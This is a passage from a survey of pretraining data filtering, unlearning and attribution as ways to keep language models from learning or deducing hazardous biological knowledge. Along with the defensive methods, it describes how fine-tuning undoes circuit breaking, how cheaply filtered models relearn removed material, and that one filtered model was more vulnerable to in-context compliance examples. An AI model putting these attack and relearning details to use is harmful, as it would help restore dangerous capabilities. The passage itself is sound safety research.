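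They applied five unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 target facts for each model. In most settings, measured effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge was given the supporting facts than when it was given only the model's confidence in the target. Some of the large percentage drops are small in absolute terms, such as the 74% fall from 0.027 to 0.007. But effectiveness also fell where unlearning had worked fairly well, in one case from 0.72 to 0.52.

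One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this was very low. But it retained the facts that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from those two facts. The inference is plausible but not certain, because a company can own buildings designed by architects other than the firm it is associated with.

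The limit a developer sets on how often the model may reach the conclusion affects how much evidence has to be removed. Suppose three independent lines of evidence would each lead a model to the right conclusion 60% of the time. Together they would do so 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. Removing one line lowers that to 84%, and removing two lowers it to 60%. If the limit is 10%, the developer has to remove all three. Wei and colleagues also found that facts the model held with low confidence contributed noticeably to the judge's inferences, so a search limited to well-known premises would miss some of the leakage. With hundreds of weak hints, as in the visitors' letters, choosing individual facts to remove is no longer feasible.

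### From facts to documents

No published attempt to apply implication-aware removal to a pretraining corpus has come to light. The work on unlearning suggests how one might go:

1. A capable model lists as many derivations of each unwanted conclusion as it can find.
2. The developer chooses a set of facts that breaks them all, counting as the cost of each fact everything that would be lost with the texts that state it.
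3. A classifier finds and removes the passages that state the chosen facts, including rewordings.
4. The developer trains a small model on the remaining text and checks whether it can reach the conclusion when it reasons aloud. If it can, some derivation is missing from the list.

Skipping the first two steps and having a model judge each document separately could miss documents that help to derive the conclusion. The newsletter, for example, is relevant only because of what the biographical dictionary contains, so the model needs the other premises too. Even then it will make mistakes. Wei and colleagues compared their model judge with three doctoral students on 50 targets. The scores correlated strongly, but the judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps, and the students missed routes when there were 50 to 100 supporting facts.

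The first step may be fast enough to be practical, since DUMIC's search took about 80 seconds per target. However, DUMIC queries a trained model to find which facts it has learned, and a developer who is still filtering the training data doesn't have that model yet. An earlier model trained on similar text could be used instead, although it may not have learned the rarer premises.

Removing passages would be better than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work on data cleaning in which unwanted text often appeared inside otherwise harmless documents. For example, removing the entry on Venn shouldn't require deleting a whole biographical dictionary.

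### Tracing an output back to its documents

Data attribution could in principle find the relevant documents without anyone listing the derivations. It estimates how much each training document contributed to something the model does. If *f* is, say, the model's probability of naming the Corn Exchange, θ its parameters, and θ₋z the parameters it would have had without document *z*, then the effect of removing *z* is

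*f*(θ₋z) − *f*(θ)

A document with a strongly negative value would be worth removing, even if it never mentions the archive's location. Retraining a model without each document in turn is impossible at this scale, so researchers use approximations.

Attribution methods, which predict how training data affects a model, vary greatly in accuracy. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Bergson*, a free software library for attribution. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data to compare predicted effects with real ones. The most exact method, which follows the whole training run backwards, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. The methods that use less compute, which look at only one or a few saved versions of the model, had correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. Of these, the one that uses the least compute scales best to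 very large datasets, as filtering a pretraining corpus would require.

A document can also influence an answer without implying it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes earlier studies in which the documents that most influenced an answer often didn't state the fact but strengthened general expectations about the entity or the type of relation. For the archive, attribution might rank articles about other archives in market towns far above the newsletter.

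Redundant derivations also violate an assumption of most attribution methods, that the effect of removing a group of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. In the example with six facts, removing any single fact leaves at least one derivation intact, so for a perfect reasoner the individual effects are all zero, and so is their sum. Yet removing Facts 1 and 3 together eliminates the conclusion. In a real model, each extra derivation makes the answer a little more likely, so the individual effects would not be exactly zero, but they could still be far too small to add up to the combined effect.

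Filtering by document scores can work badly, as Matlin and colleagues show with a project to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by 21%. Scoring individual tokens and separating toxic passages from harmless text that shared common words with them worked much better.

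The closest attempt at filtering hazardous knowledge this way is an experiment by Quirke and colleagues. They took a model from *Deep Ignorance* whose training data had been strongly filtered for biological threats, fine-tuned it mostly on biosecurity text, and used the most exact method to find the tokens that helped it on a multiple-choice test. They then retrained it without the top 10% of tokens. Its loss on the test rose by 0.062, which means the right answers became about 6% less probable on average. When they removed 10% at random instead, the loss rose by 0.003.

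Attribution found the tokens that mattered more, but the effect was modest. Nearly all the text was already on the dangerous topic, so the experiment didn't test whether attribution can pick out harmless-looking premises from ordinary text. Quirke and colleagues' library includes a test of how well attribution retrieves texts that logically entail a given fact, which is much closer to what a developer would need.

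Attribution has also succeeded at finding examples that are openly bad. In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removing the 30 training examples that attribution ranked as most unsafe improved a model's safety more than removing 30 that a classifier chose. An explicit-statement filter could have a fair chance of catching such examples too.

### A list that nobody wants to write

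Every form of implication-aware removal starts with a list of conclusions that the model must not reach. The developer knows what to list when the conclusion is a private address or a trade secret, but for dangerous science, the list can only include conclusions that somebody has already thought of. A list written before 1986 could not have included Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, even though all the premises were in print.

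The list would also be dangerous, because the derivations written out beside each conclusion would make it more useful to an attacker than most of the documents it helps to remove. A developer could restrict it to a few vetted experts and run the search on isolated computers. But if the filtered corpus were public, anyone could compare it with the original web pages and ask why certain harmless passages were missing. Attribution carries a similar risk, as Matlin and colleagues acknowledge, because knowing which data produced a harmful skill could help someone concentrate that skill. Quirke and colleagues did not release the artefacts from their biosecurity experiment.

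The remaining difficulty is that premises are often useful for other purposes. The archive was easy to protect because Facts 1 and 3 had almost no other use. If every derivation of a dangerous conclusion contains a similarly obscure step, a minimum cut will remove those steps and keep the textbooks. If one derivation uses only common knowledge, such as the properties of a widely used reagent, the developer has to remove a fact that thousands of documents state and many people need. That fact would probably also follow from others, as Fact 2 did once the club history appeared. Unlearning has the same problem. *GONE* (2026) reports that its method reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts when they were closely entangled with the target.

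DUMIC uses a model's confidence in a fact to measure how much would be lost by removing it, but this only partly solves the problem, since a model can be very sure of a useless fact. A better measure would count the harmless questions that depend on each fact, as in the Telby table, but nobody can list all the questions that people might ask a general-purpose model. A developer who can't list the conclusions or measure the loss from removing each premise can still remove the whole topic, as *Deep Ignorance* did, without working out any derivations.

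## Filtering whole topics from training data

Suppose the developer stops tracing derivations and instead removes every text that mentions the Harrow archive. This removes the newsletter, and Fact 1 with it, as well as any text containing Fact 3, that the archive shares a building with the chess club. These are the two facts whose removal did the least damage in the Telby example, and the developer has removed both without knowing that either mattered.

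The same filter breaks every chain of facts that starts from the archive, because the first fact in the chain has to mention the archive. It also removes the hints scattered across the 300 visitors' letters, because every letter names the archive.

A topic filter fails when the premises for a filtered fact can be found in texts on other subjects. Many scientific conclusions rest partly on general principles, which appear in many kinds of text. A filter for Raynaud's disease would remove the articles on Raynaud patients that Swanson used but keep those on fish oil, as well as other medical texts on thick blood and poor circulation. A model trained on these might still suggest fish oil to someone who complains of cold, painful fingers. The developer could widen the filter to cover all circulatory disorders, but the model would then lose much more useful medical knowledge.

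### Building the filter

*Deep Ignorance* describes a large experiment on topic filtering by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted a model that lacked proxy knowledge, meaning harmless biology that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. They measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test with 1,273 questions. The test's makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers containing proxy knowledge, including those used to write the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology.

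The filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. To build the list, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the 24,453 papers and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks.

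Some of the terms are names of ordinary laboratory supplies, such as a widely used enzyme and a DNA extraction kit, which could well serve as bridge entities. The keyword stage passes a paper that mentions only one of these supplies but flags a paper that mentions two, even if the paper doesn't come close to a dangerous conclusion.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that estimates the probability that a text contains proxy knowledge. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled texts, about a third of them positive examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled texts were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear in other forms, so they had a model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled. They set the cut-off very low, so the classifier rejects a document if it gives any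 part a probability above 1.05%.

Training had two phases, 500 billion tokens of web pages followed by 50 billion tokens with a higher share of science and worked instructions. The researchers compared two main filters:

- The strong filter removes every document that the keywords flag, in both phases. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second.
- The weak filter does the same in the first phase, so it also removed 8.42% there. In the second phase it removes a flagged document only if the classifier rejects it too, which came to 4.96%.

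Filtering took little computation. Building both stages and applying them throughout would take about 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. The weak filter as described needs 0.61%, because keyword matching in the first phase requires no graphics processors.

The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. The weak filter removed documents including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled in 2020. For another model, they used both stages throughout and raised the classifier's cut-off to 50%, which removed only 0.94% of the first-phase documents. If the classifier is roughly right at that setting, almost nine in ten of the roughly 35 million documents that the keywords alone removed contained no proxy knowledge.

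### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers also gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right and kept the other 868 as a more robust multiple-choice test.

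For a second format, called cloze, the model sees only the question. The researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers separately and count the most probable as its choice. Long answers would lose out if one simply multiplied the probabilities of their tokens, so the score is an average over the answer's *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token *i* | question and earlier tokens of the answer)

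The cloze format hides the answer options, so the model can't compare them or rule any out. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, which left 1,076. Cloze is a harder test but still artificial, because the model only has to rank four prewritten answers.

A further experiment suggests that such scores can rise without a gain in knowledge. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 papers to contain false information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the second training phase. The filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge often went up, although the researchers had expected the false papers to make the models even more ignorant. They suspect that the papers familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess.

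### Closed-book results

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered data, some of the remaining text was repeated to reach that total. The table shows closed-book results, where the prompt contains no supporting passage, and scores on general tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, and the last column is the average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

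| Filter | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Strong | 35% | 24% | 43% | 56% |
| Weak | 34% | 27% | 45% | 58% |
| Both stages throughout | 35% | 26% | 44% | 57% |

The filtered models do about as well as random guessing on cloze questions. With 1,076 questions, guessing would usually score between 22% and 28%, and all three filtered models score in that range.

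On multiple choice, the filtered models still score clearly above chance, by 9 or 10 percentage points compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice texts raised both kinds of model by only two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them. The filtered models may be using shortcuts in the questions that remained after 405 were removed. They may also be using general biology, which the filter left in, to rule out some options, and that would be a simple kind of deduction. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

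The unfiltered model wasn't especially knowledgeable. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is slightly larger but was trained on far more text, scores 65% on the robust multiple-choice questions and 46% on cloze. The filter therefore had less knowledge to suppress than it would have in a commercial model.

### Relearning the removed text

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a developer who releases one needs to know how quickly it can learn the filtered material. The researchers fine-tuned their models on two passes through the 24,453 papers. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, equal to roughly 0.06% of the original training text.

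*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as any model with a safeguard added after training. The comparison was mainly with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change what the filtered models knew about the removed topic.

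A plausible reason that filtering resists fine-tuning better than a safeguard added after training is that the safeguard leaves the knowledge in the parameters, where a little fine-tuning can make it usable again. A filtered model has to learn the topic from the beginning, and training on each paper twice may not be enough. If so, the resistance comes from how slowly models learn facts, and an attacker who used more text or trained for longer could overcome it.

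The researchers consider 10,000 steps a modest amount. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect good training text to be the bigger obstacle, since the test and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make. A determined group might still find such text, especially since it can search for the published papers that the filter removed.

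The speed of relearning is also indirect evidence of whether the filter removed premises. A model that had learned all the premises and lacked only the conclusions would probably pick up the conclusions quickly, because each would fit with what it had already learned. The slow relearning suggests that the filter also removed much of the surrounding knowledge, though the study did not include a model missing only the conclusions for comparison.

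### Effects on other knowledge

Filtering hardly lowers the models' average scores on general tests, and the model trained with the weak filter averages two points higher than the unfiltered model. Nearly all of that gain comes from one reading test, on which the score rose from 47% to 54%. The gain may be chance, since only one model was trained per filter, or it may come from the text that replaced the removed documents. To keep the share of science in the training data about the same, the researchers used replacement documents that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had accepted.

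High-school and college biology questions are the more demanding check, and the filtered models did not do notably worse on them than the unfiltered one. The researchers left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The loss of useful knowledge is probably greatest in these fields, so the study doesn't show whether a filtered model could still help a virology student. Tests of broad knowledge also reveal little about the many individual facts lost with the 35 million removed documents.

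### How much of the effect is blocked deduction?

Every filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed premises and conclusions together, so the results can't show how much of the fall in scores comes from losing the premises needed for deduction and how much from losing direct statements of the conclusions.

A better experiment would add a model trained with only the passages that state the answers to the test questions removed. This should be feasible, since many of the answers come from known papers. If this model scored 33% on the cloze questions, removing those passages would account for three points of the 12-point fall from 36% to 24%, and removing the rest of the topic would account for the other nine. Some of those nine points might not be due to blocked deduction, because the narrow filter might have missed some rewordings of the answers.

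Most of the fall in this study probably came from missing statements, with blocked deduction playing a small part. The tests didn't let the models write out their reasoning, and open models of about this size rarely combined facts when they had to answer at once. A filter that removed only explicit statements might therefore have achieved much of the fall. With a larger model that can write out its reasoning, topic filtering and explicit-statement filtering could give very different results, but nobody has published the comparison. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but it too removes text by subject.

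A topic filter leaves another route open, because the filtered models could still answer well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering behaviour

Filtering seems much less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at keeping knowledge out of a model. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that their models, even after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

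*Deep Ignorance* tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from one of those groups, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The attacks used examples of compliance with harmful requests, placed either in the prompt or in fine-tuning data. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was substantially more vulnerable to examples in the prompt.

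Their explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity or a willingness to comply with any request is a general tendency that requires no particular fact. An insult needs only common words and an idea of what hurts people, which are in practically every document, so a filter would have to remove the language itself to make insults impossible. But a model can't easily guess a specific laboratory result from ordinary prose.

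This remains a hypothesis. The two sets of experiments used different models, filters and tests, so something other than the difference between knowledge and behaviour might explain the results. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing a wider range of studies, also write that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better across broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Dangerous conclusions that follow from textbook facts may fall somewhere in between, because they are knowledge but their premises can be nearly as widespread as the words and ideas that make up an insult.

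### What developers say they filter

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its training data and one without. They tried six ways of finding such text. Having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document was the most accurate in their tests, but it would have been too expensive for a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller classifier.

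On multiple-choice questions from the WMDP tests, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model scored above chance. It caused no significant drop on general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, described these results as similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, a project O'Brien led. They do point in the same direction, but two thirds of the above-chance score survived. Chen and colleagues didn't exclude questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, so some of what survived may not be knowledge.

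The experiment by Chen and colleagues also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training. They tested their classifiers on documents written by a model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best. But when they required Sonnet to confirm what the small classifier had flagged, the trained model's score on harmful questions rose slightly compared with no filtering. They suspect that real training documents were too different from the artificial ones. They left testing whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge to future work.

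OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company wrote in the model card that it had filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI also reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered version.

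Other large developers have also mentioned filtering. *Deep Ignorance* found that, as of August 2025, none of them had said precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much of it there was, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who conceived the study, told Fortune that these companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and some kinds of personal data. The report describes no filter for dangerous science, but Reflection plans filters tailored to individual harms for future models. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of routine laboratory knowledge in molecular biology, where 33% is already better than the median expert. Such knowledge is mostly harmless, and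 Reflection judges that Beam adds no material biological risk compared with similar open models. But a model that knows this much ordinary biology also has many premises from which it might deduce filtered facts.

Bengio and colleagues consider filtering an effective way to prevent some unwanted capabilities, but difficult to carry out. It can be expensive, classifiers make mistakes, and removing text can lower the quality of what remains. Whether a text is harmful also often depends on its context. The internet is in many languages, and a filter that misses one can leave the whole topic in the training data. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, was trained only on English and may have misclassified translation exercises.

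For open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues write that removing harmful examples can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than later defences, though it may also reduce useful abilities. The figure appears to come from *Deep Ignorance*, so it isn't independent confirmation of that paper's result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". That claim is about how long the ignorance lasts. Filtering can be hard to undo and still leave a model enough premises to deduce the missing facts.

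### The same tool in a censor's hands

A filter that can remove information about a branch of virology from training data can also remove information about a massacre or an opposition party. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making AI safe are also methods for censorship, since the technique doesn't restrict who chooses what to remove. Keyword lists are enough to remove particular facts or historical events. Classifiers can also remove a viewpoint, and better language models are making classifiers easier to build.

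Giving a finished model hidden instructions is cheap, and the instructions are easy to change, but their effect is superficial. Filtering has the deepest effect on a model, but few organisations can do it because it requires access to the whole training process, a great deal of computing power and considerable expertise. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese AI companies remove politically "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Censorship in one country can also unintentionally affect models made elsewhere. Western models have shown signs of censorship when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because the available text in simplified Chinese is already censored.

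Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that this danger is exaggerated, because governments have other means of censorship, such as banning foreign models, and because courts and the law restrain governments and companies in liberal democracies. They answer that these legal protections depend on a state's willingness and ability to enforce them, and that many countries have no such laws. They still want safety research to continue, because without safeguards criminals and terrorists could use the models much more easily.

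The objection is a good reason for oversight but a weak one against publishing research on filters for dangerous biology. Companies were already filtering political text in 2024, before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, and a state that controls a developer doesn't need published research to write a keyword list. Even if censors delete every account of a banned protest, the training data may still mention that week's closed stations, cancelled flights and sudden resignations, from which a capable model might infer that something happened. Ball and Hackemann overlook this possibility when they write that a model can't generate information absent from its training data unless someone supplies it later.

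Secrecy is a harder problem. Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, so that outsiders can find out what a model has been kept from learning. But safety researchers have reasons to withhold this information, and *Deep Ignorance* redacts its criteria for which terms and documents count as a biological risk. When a filter list is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it covers dangerous biology or forbidden politics. An auditor could find out by reading a random sample of the removed documents in confidence. The sample would also show how often the filter removed unrelated documents, such as stories about oil prices and basketball, along with the virology.

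## Finer filters, larger models and the cost to useful knowledge

Lowering a classifier's threshold for rejecting text removes more of the facts from which a model could deduce an unwanted conclusion, but it also removes more harmless text. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic adjust the threshold to trade safety against usefulness. The quality of that tradeoff depends on how accurately the filter identifies unwanted text and how much a model can deduce from the rest.

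### What a wider filter removes

A filter's *recall* is the share of unwanted passages it removes, and its *precision* is the share of removed passages that were unwanted. Raising one usually lowers the other.

Suppose a collection of a million passages contains the premises for 100 unwanted conclusions. Each conclusion follows from its own pair of premises, and each premise appears in five passages, so 1,000 passages state a premise. The table compares four filters using invented numbers.

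| Filter | Passages removed | Premise passages among them | Harmless passages lost | Precision | Recall | Conclusions still deducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 40% | 98 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 40% | 80% | 45 |
| Wide | 10,000 | 950 | 9,050 | 9.5% | 95% | 5 |
| Very wide | 50,000 | 990 | 49,010 | 2% | 99% | fewer than 1 |

A conclusion stays deducible if at least one passage survives for each of its premises. If the filter misses passages independently, then at 80% recall a premise stated in five passages survives with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%, and two such premises both survive with probability 0.67² ≈ 45%.

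The narrow filter removes 40% of the premise passages but blocks only two of the 100 conclusions. The very wide filter blocks about five more conclusions than the wide one but also removes another 40,000 harmless passages. In practice, a filter that misses one statement of a premise will often miss the others too. At the same recall, the misses would then be concentrated on fewer premises, so fewer conclusions would remain deducible. However, those premises might be hard to catch at any threshold.

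Real classifiers face the same trade-off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports a precision of 44% at 98% recall for the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, so more than half of what the classifier rejects at that setting is harmless.

### Filtering single tokens

Filters lose some harmless text only because they delete a whole document to remove one sentence. But a model can learn from such sentences if they are left in, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford therefore filter token by token. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

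They labelled the tokens in four steps:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states down into features, to find 600 features in Google's Gemma 2 9B that respond to medical content.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens to which at least one feature responded, and repeated this until nothing changed. This way, the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label.
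4. Running Gemma over an entire training corpus would cost too much, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may be about medicine or computers depending on the words around it.

The classifier still disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens.

Rathi and Radford then either masked the medical tokens or removed them. The model still reads masked tokens but never trains to predict them, while a placeholder replaces each removed token. Rathi and Radford note that masking may let a model come to understand medical terms from context, much as other models inferred hidden cities from distances. Removal makes this harder because all medical tokens share one placeholder.

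One study compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters and varying the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering.

After filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and didn't affect other subjects. Document filtering had about the same effect outside medicine but left more medical knowledge in place. When the token-filtered models answered common health questions in their own words, a judge model rated their answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type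 of bacteria".

When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold until the filter removes nearly all medical text, along with much of the harmless text near it. Larger models can still learn the harmless knowledge from the remaining text. The balance between medical and other knowledge therefore improved as the models grew, although the more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything.

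Token filtering also left the models poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to teach such a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other. The models could still tell medical text from other text, and the filtering made it easier to teach them to refuse medical questions.

### Do larger models rebuild what was removed?

Rathi and Radford's main result is that filtering set larger models back further than smaller ones. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth as much computation as the filtered one when the filter removed documents, and less than a 7,000th as much when it removed tokens. The difference was smaller in smaller models. This seems to be evidence against the idea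 that scale helps a model work out what a filter has removed, which one might expect because newer models combine stored facts better than older ones.

The 7,000 is probably partly an extrapolation, because training the largest model (1,800 million parameters) took only about 870 times as much computation as training the smallest (61 million). Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the ratio is about (1,800 / 61)². The direction of the trend is better supported than the exact figure. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which they can't get from text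 on other subjects.

However, these comparisons only measure how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one of the same size. A larger filtered model may still contain more medical knowledge than a smaller filtered one. Rathi and Radford's filtered models got better at predicting medical text as their size increased, though more slowly than unfiltered models.

Safety depends on how often a filtered model reaches a dangerous conclusion, not on how much less often it does so than an unfiltered model. Suppose that, as models grow, this rate rises from 2% to 15% with filtering and from 20% to 90% without it. If the developer had set the limit at 10%, the filter was sufficient for the small model but isn't for the large one. This is true even though the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown from 18 to 75 percentage points, which makes filtering seem more effective.

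### The same pattern in protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found both a wider gap and a higher absolute level in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences in much the same way as other language models learn from text. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins, then tested how well the models could make predictions about viral proteins from what they had learned about other proteins.

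One test compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones.

Filtering had no clear effect on this test in models with up to 150 million parameters, but it lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million and by 0.124 at 3 billion. On a test of predicting protein structure, it lowered the score by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion.

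So larger models learned some of the missing ability from related data, but much less than they would have learned from the withheld data. Narrower filters, which withheld only some groups of viruses, mostly affected predictions about those groups. This also suggests that the models couldn't infer much about one group from related groups.

Further training on the withheld proteins restored almost all the lost performance. Larger models needed more computation, but even the largest needed less than $80 worth. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard for models like these.

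Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed more data to recover, as a share of their original training data, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model per combination of size and filter, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

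### Learning a rule without seeing it used

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested more directly how much of a skill a model can learn without any examples of it. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games in which nobody was ever in check. A player is in check when their king is attacked, and they must respond to the attack at once. They then showed the models pairs of positions in which a player was in check. Each pair had the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second.

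A model with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of the pairs, and a model with 163 million parameters did so for 78%. A model that ignored the position would score zero, and models trained on all kinds of games scored 93% to 97%. The larger model had therefore done what a developer who filters training data would fear, by reconstructing more of a rule when its training data contained no examples of anyone following it.

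But direct examples contributed much more. In other experiments, the models read replies to checks but practised predicting only a fraction *f* of them. Marosi and Antal compared models that had made the same general progress, measured by how well they predicted everything else. The odds of a legal reply were roughly

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

where odds(1) is for a model that practised on every reply and odds(0) for one that practised on none. By their estimates, odds(0) was about 13% of odds(1) early in training but only about 1.4% late in training.

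If a filter misses 3% of the examples of a skill, those examples contribute 3% of the odds that full practice would give, throughout training. The rest of the data contributes 0.97 × 13% ≈ 13% early in training and 0.97 × 1.4% ≈ 1.4% late. If dangerous knowledge followed the same pattern, the documents that a filter missed would eventually matter more than everything the model could infer from other text. However, the formula worked well without further adjustment only for this chess rule and for the capitals of countries. Deducing a conclusion from two plainly stated premises may work quite differently.

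The test with capitals used 7-billion-parameter models and ordinary web text. The models could read the names of capitals but weren't trained to predict them where the text stated a country's capital. Marosi and Antal then restored this training at different points. From the last point, which was the most favourable, the models reached a set level of accuracy with 1.1% to 1.8% of the tokens they would have needed from scratch. One of them needed 12 times as many tokens to learn false capitals as to learn the true ones, compared with 1.3 times as many when training from scratch. The model must therefore have already learned something about the true capitals, even though it couldn't reliably state them.

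As models improve, filtering leaves them further behind unfiltered models, but anyone who has the missing data can teach it to them more easily. Rathi and Radford also warn that the first trend could reverse at larger scales, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

None of these experiments tested whether a model could deduce a particular conclusion from premises left in its training data, and none let the model write out its reasoning. Much of medicine, such as the right dose of a drug, doesn't follow from anything outside medicine. A filtered model could therefore do very badly on medical text as a whole and still deduce the few medical conclusions that follow from other subjects.

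### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Since some unwanted text will always get past a classifier, Shilov and colleagues try to control where the model stores what it learns from that text. They reserve a small part of each layer for unwanted knowledge. In a test on Wikipedia, this was one of the 32 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP. What happens in training depends on how the classifier has labelled the text:

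- If the text is clearly unwanted, the model uses all its parameters, but training changes only the reserved ones.
- If the text is clearly harmless, the reserved parameters are zero, so the model learns to work without them.
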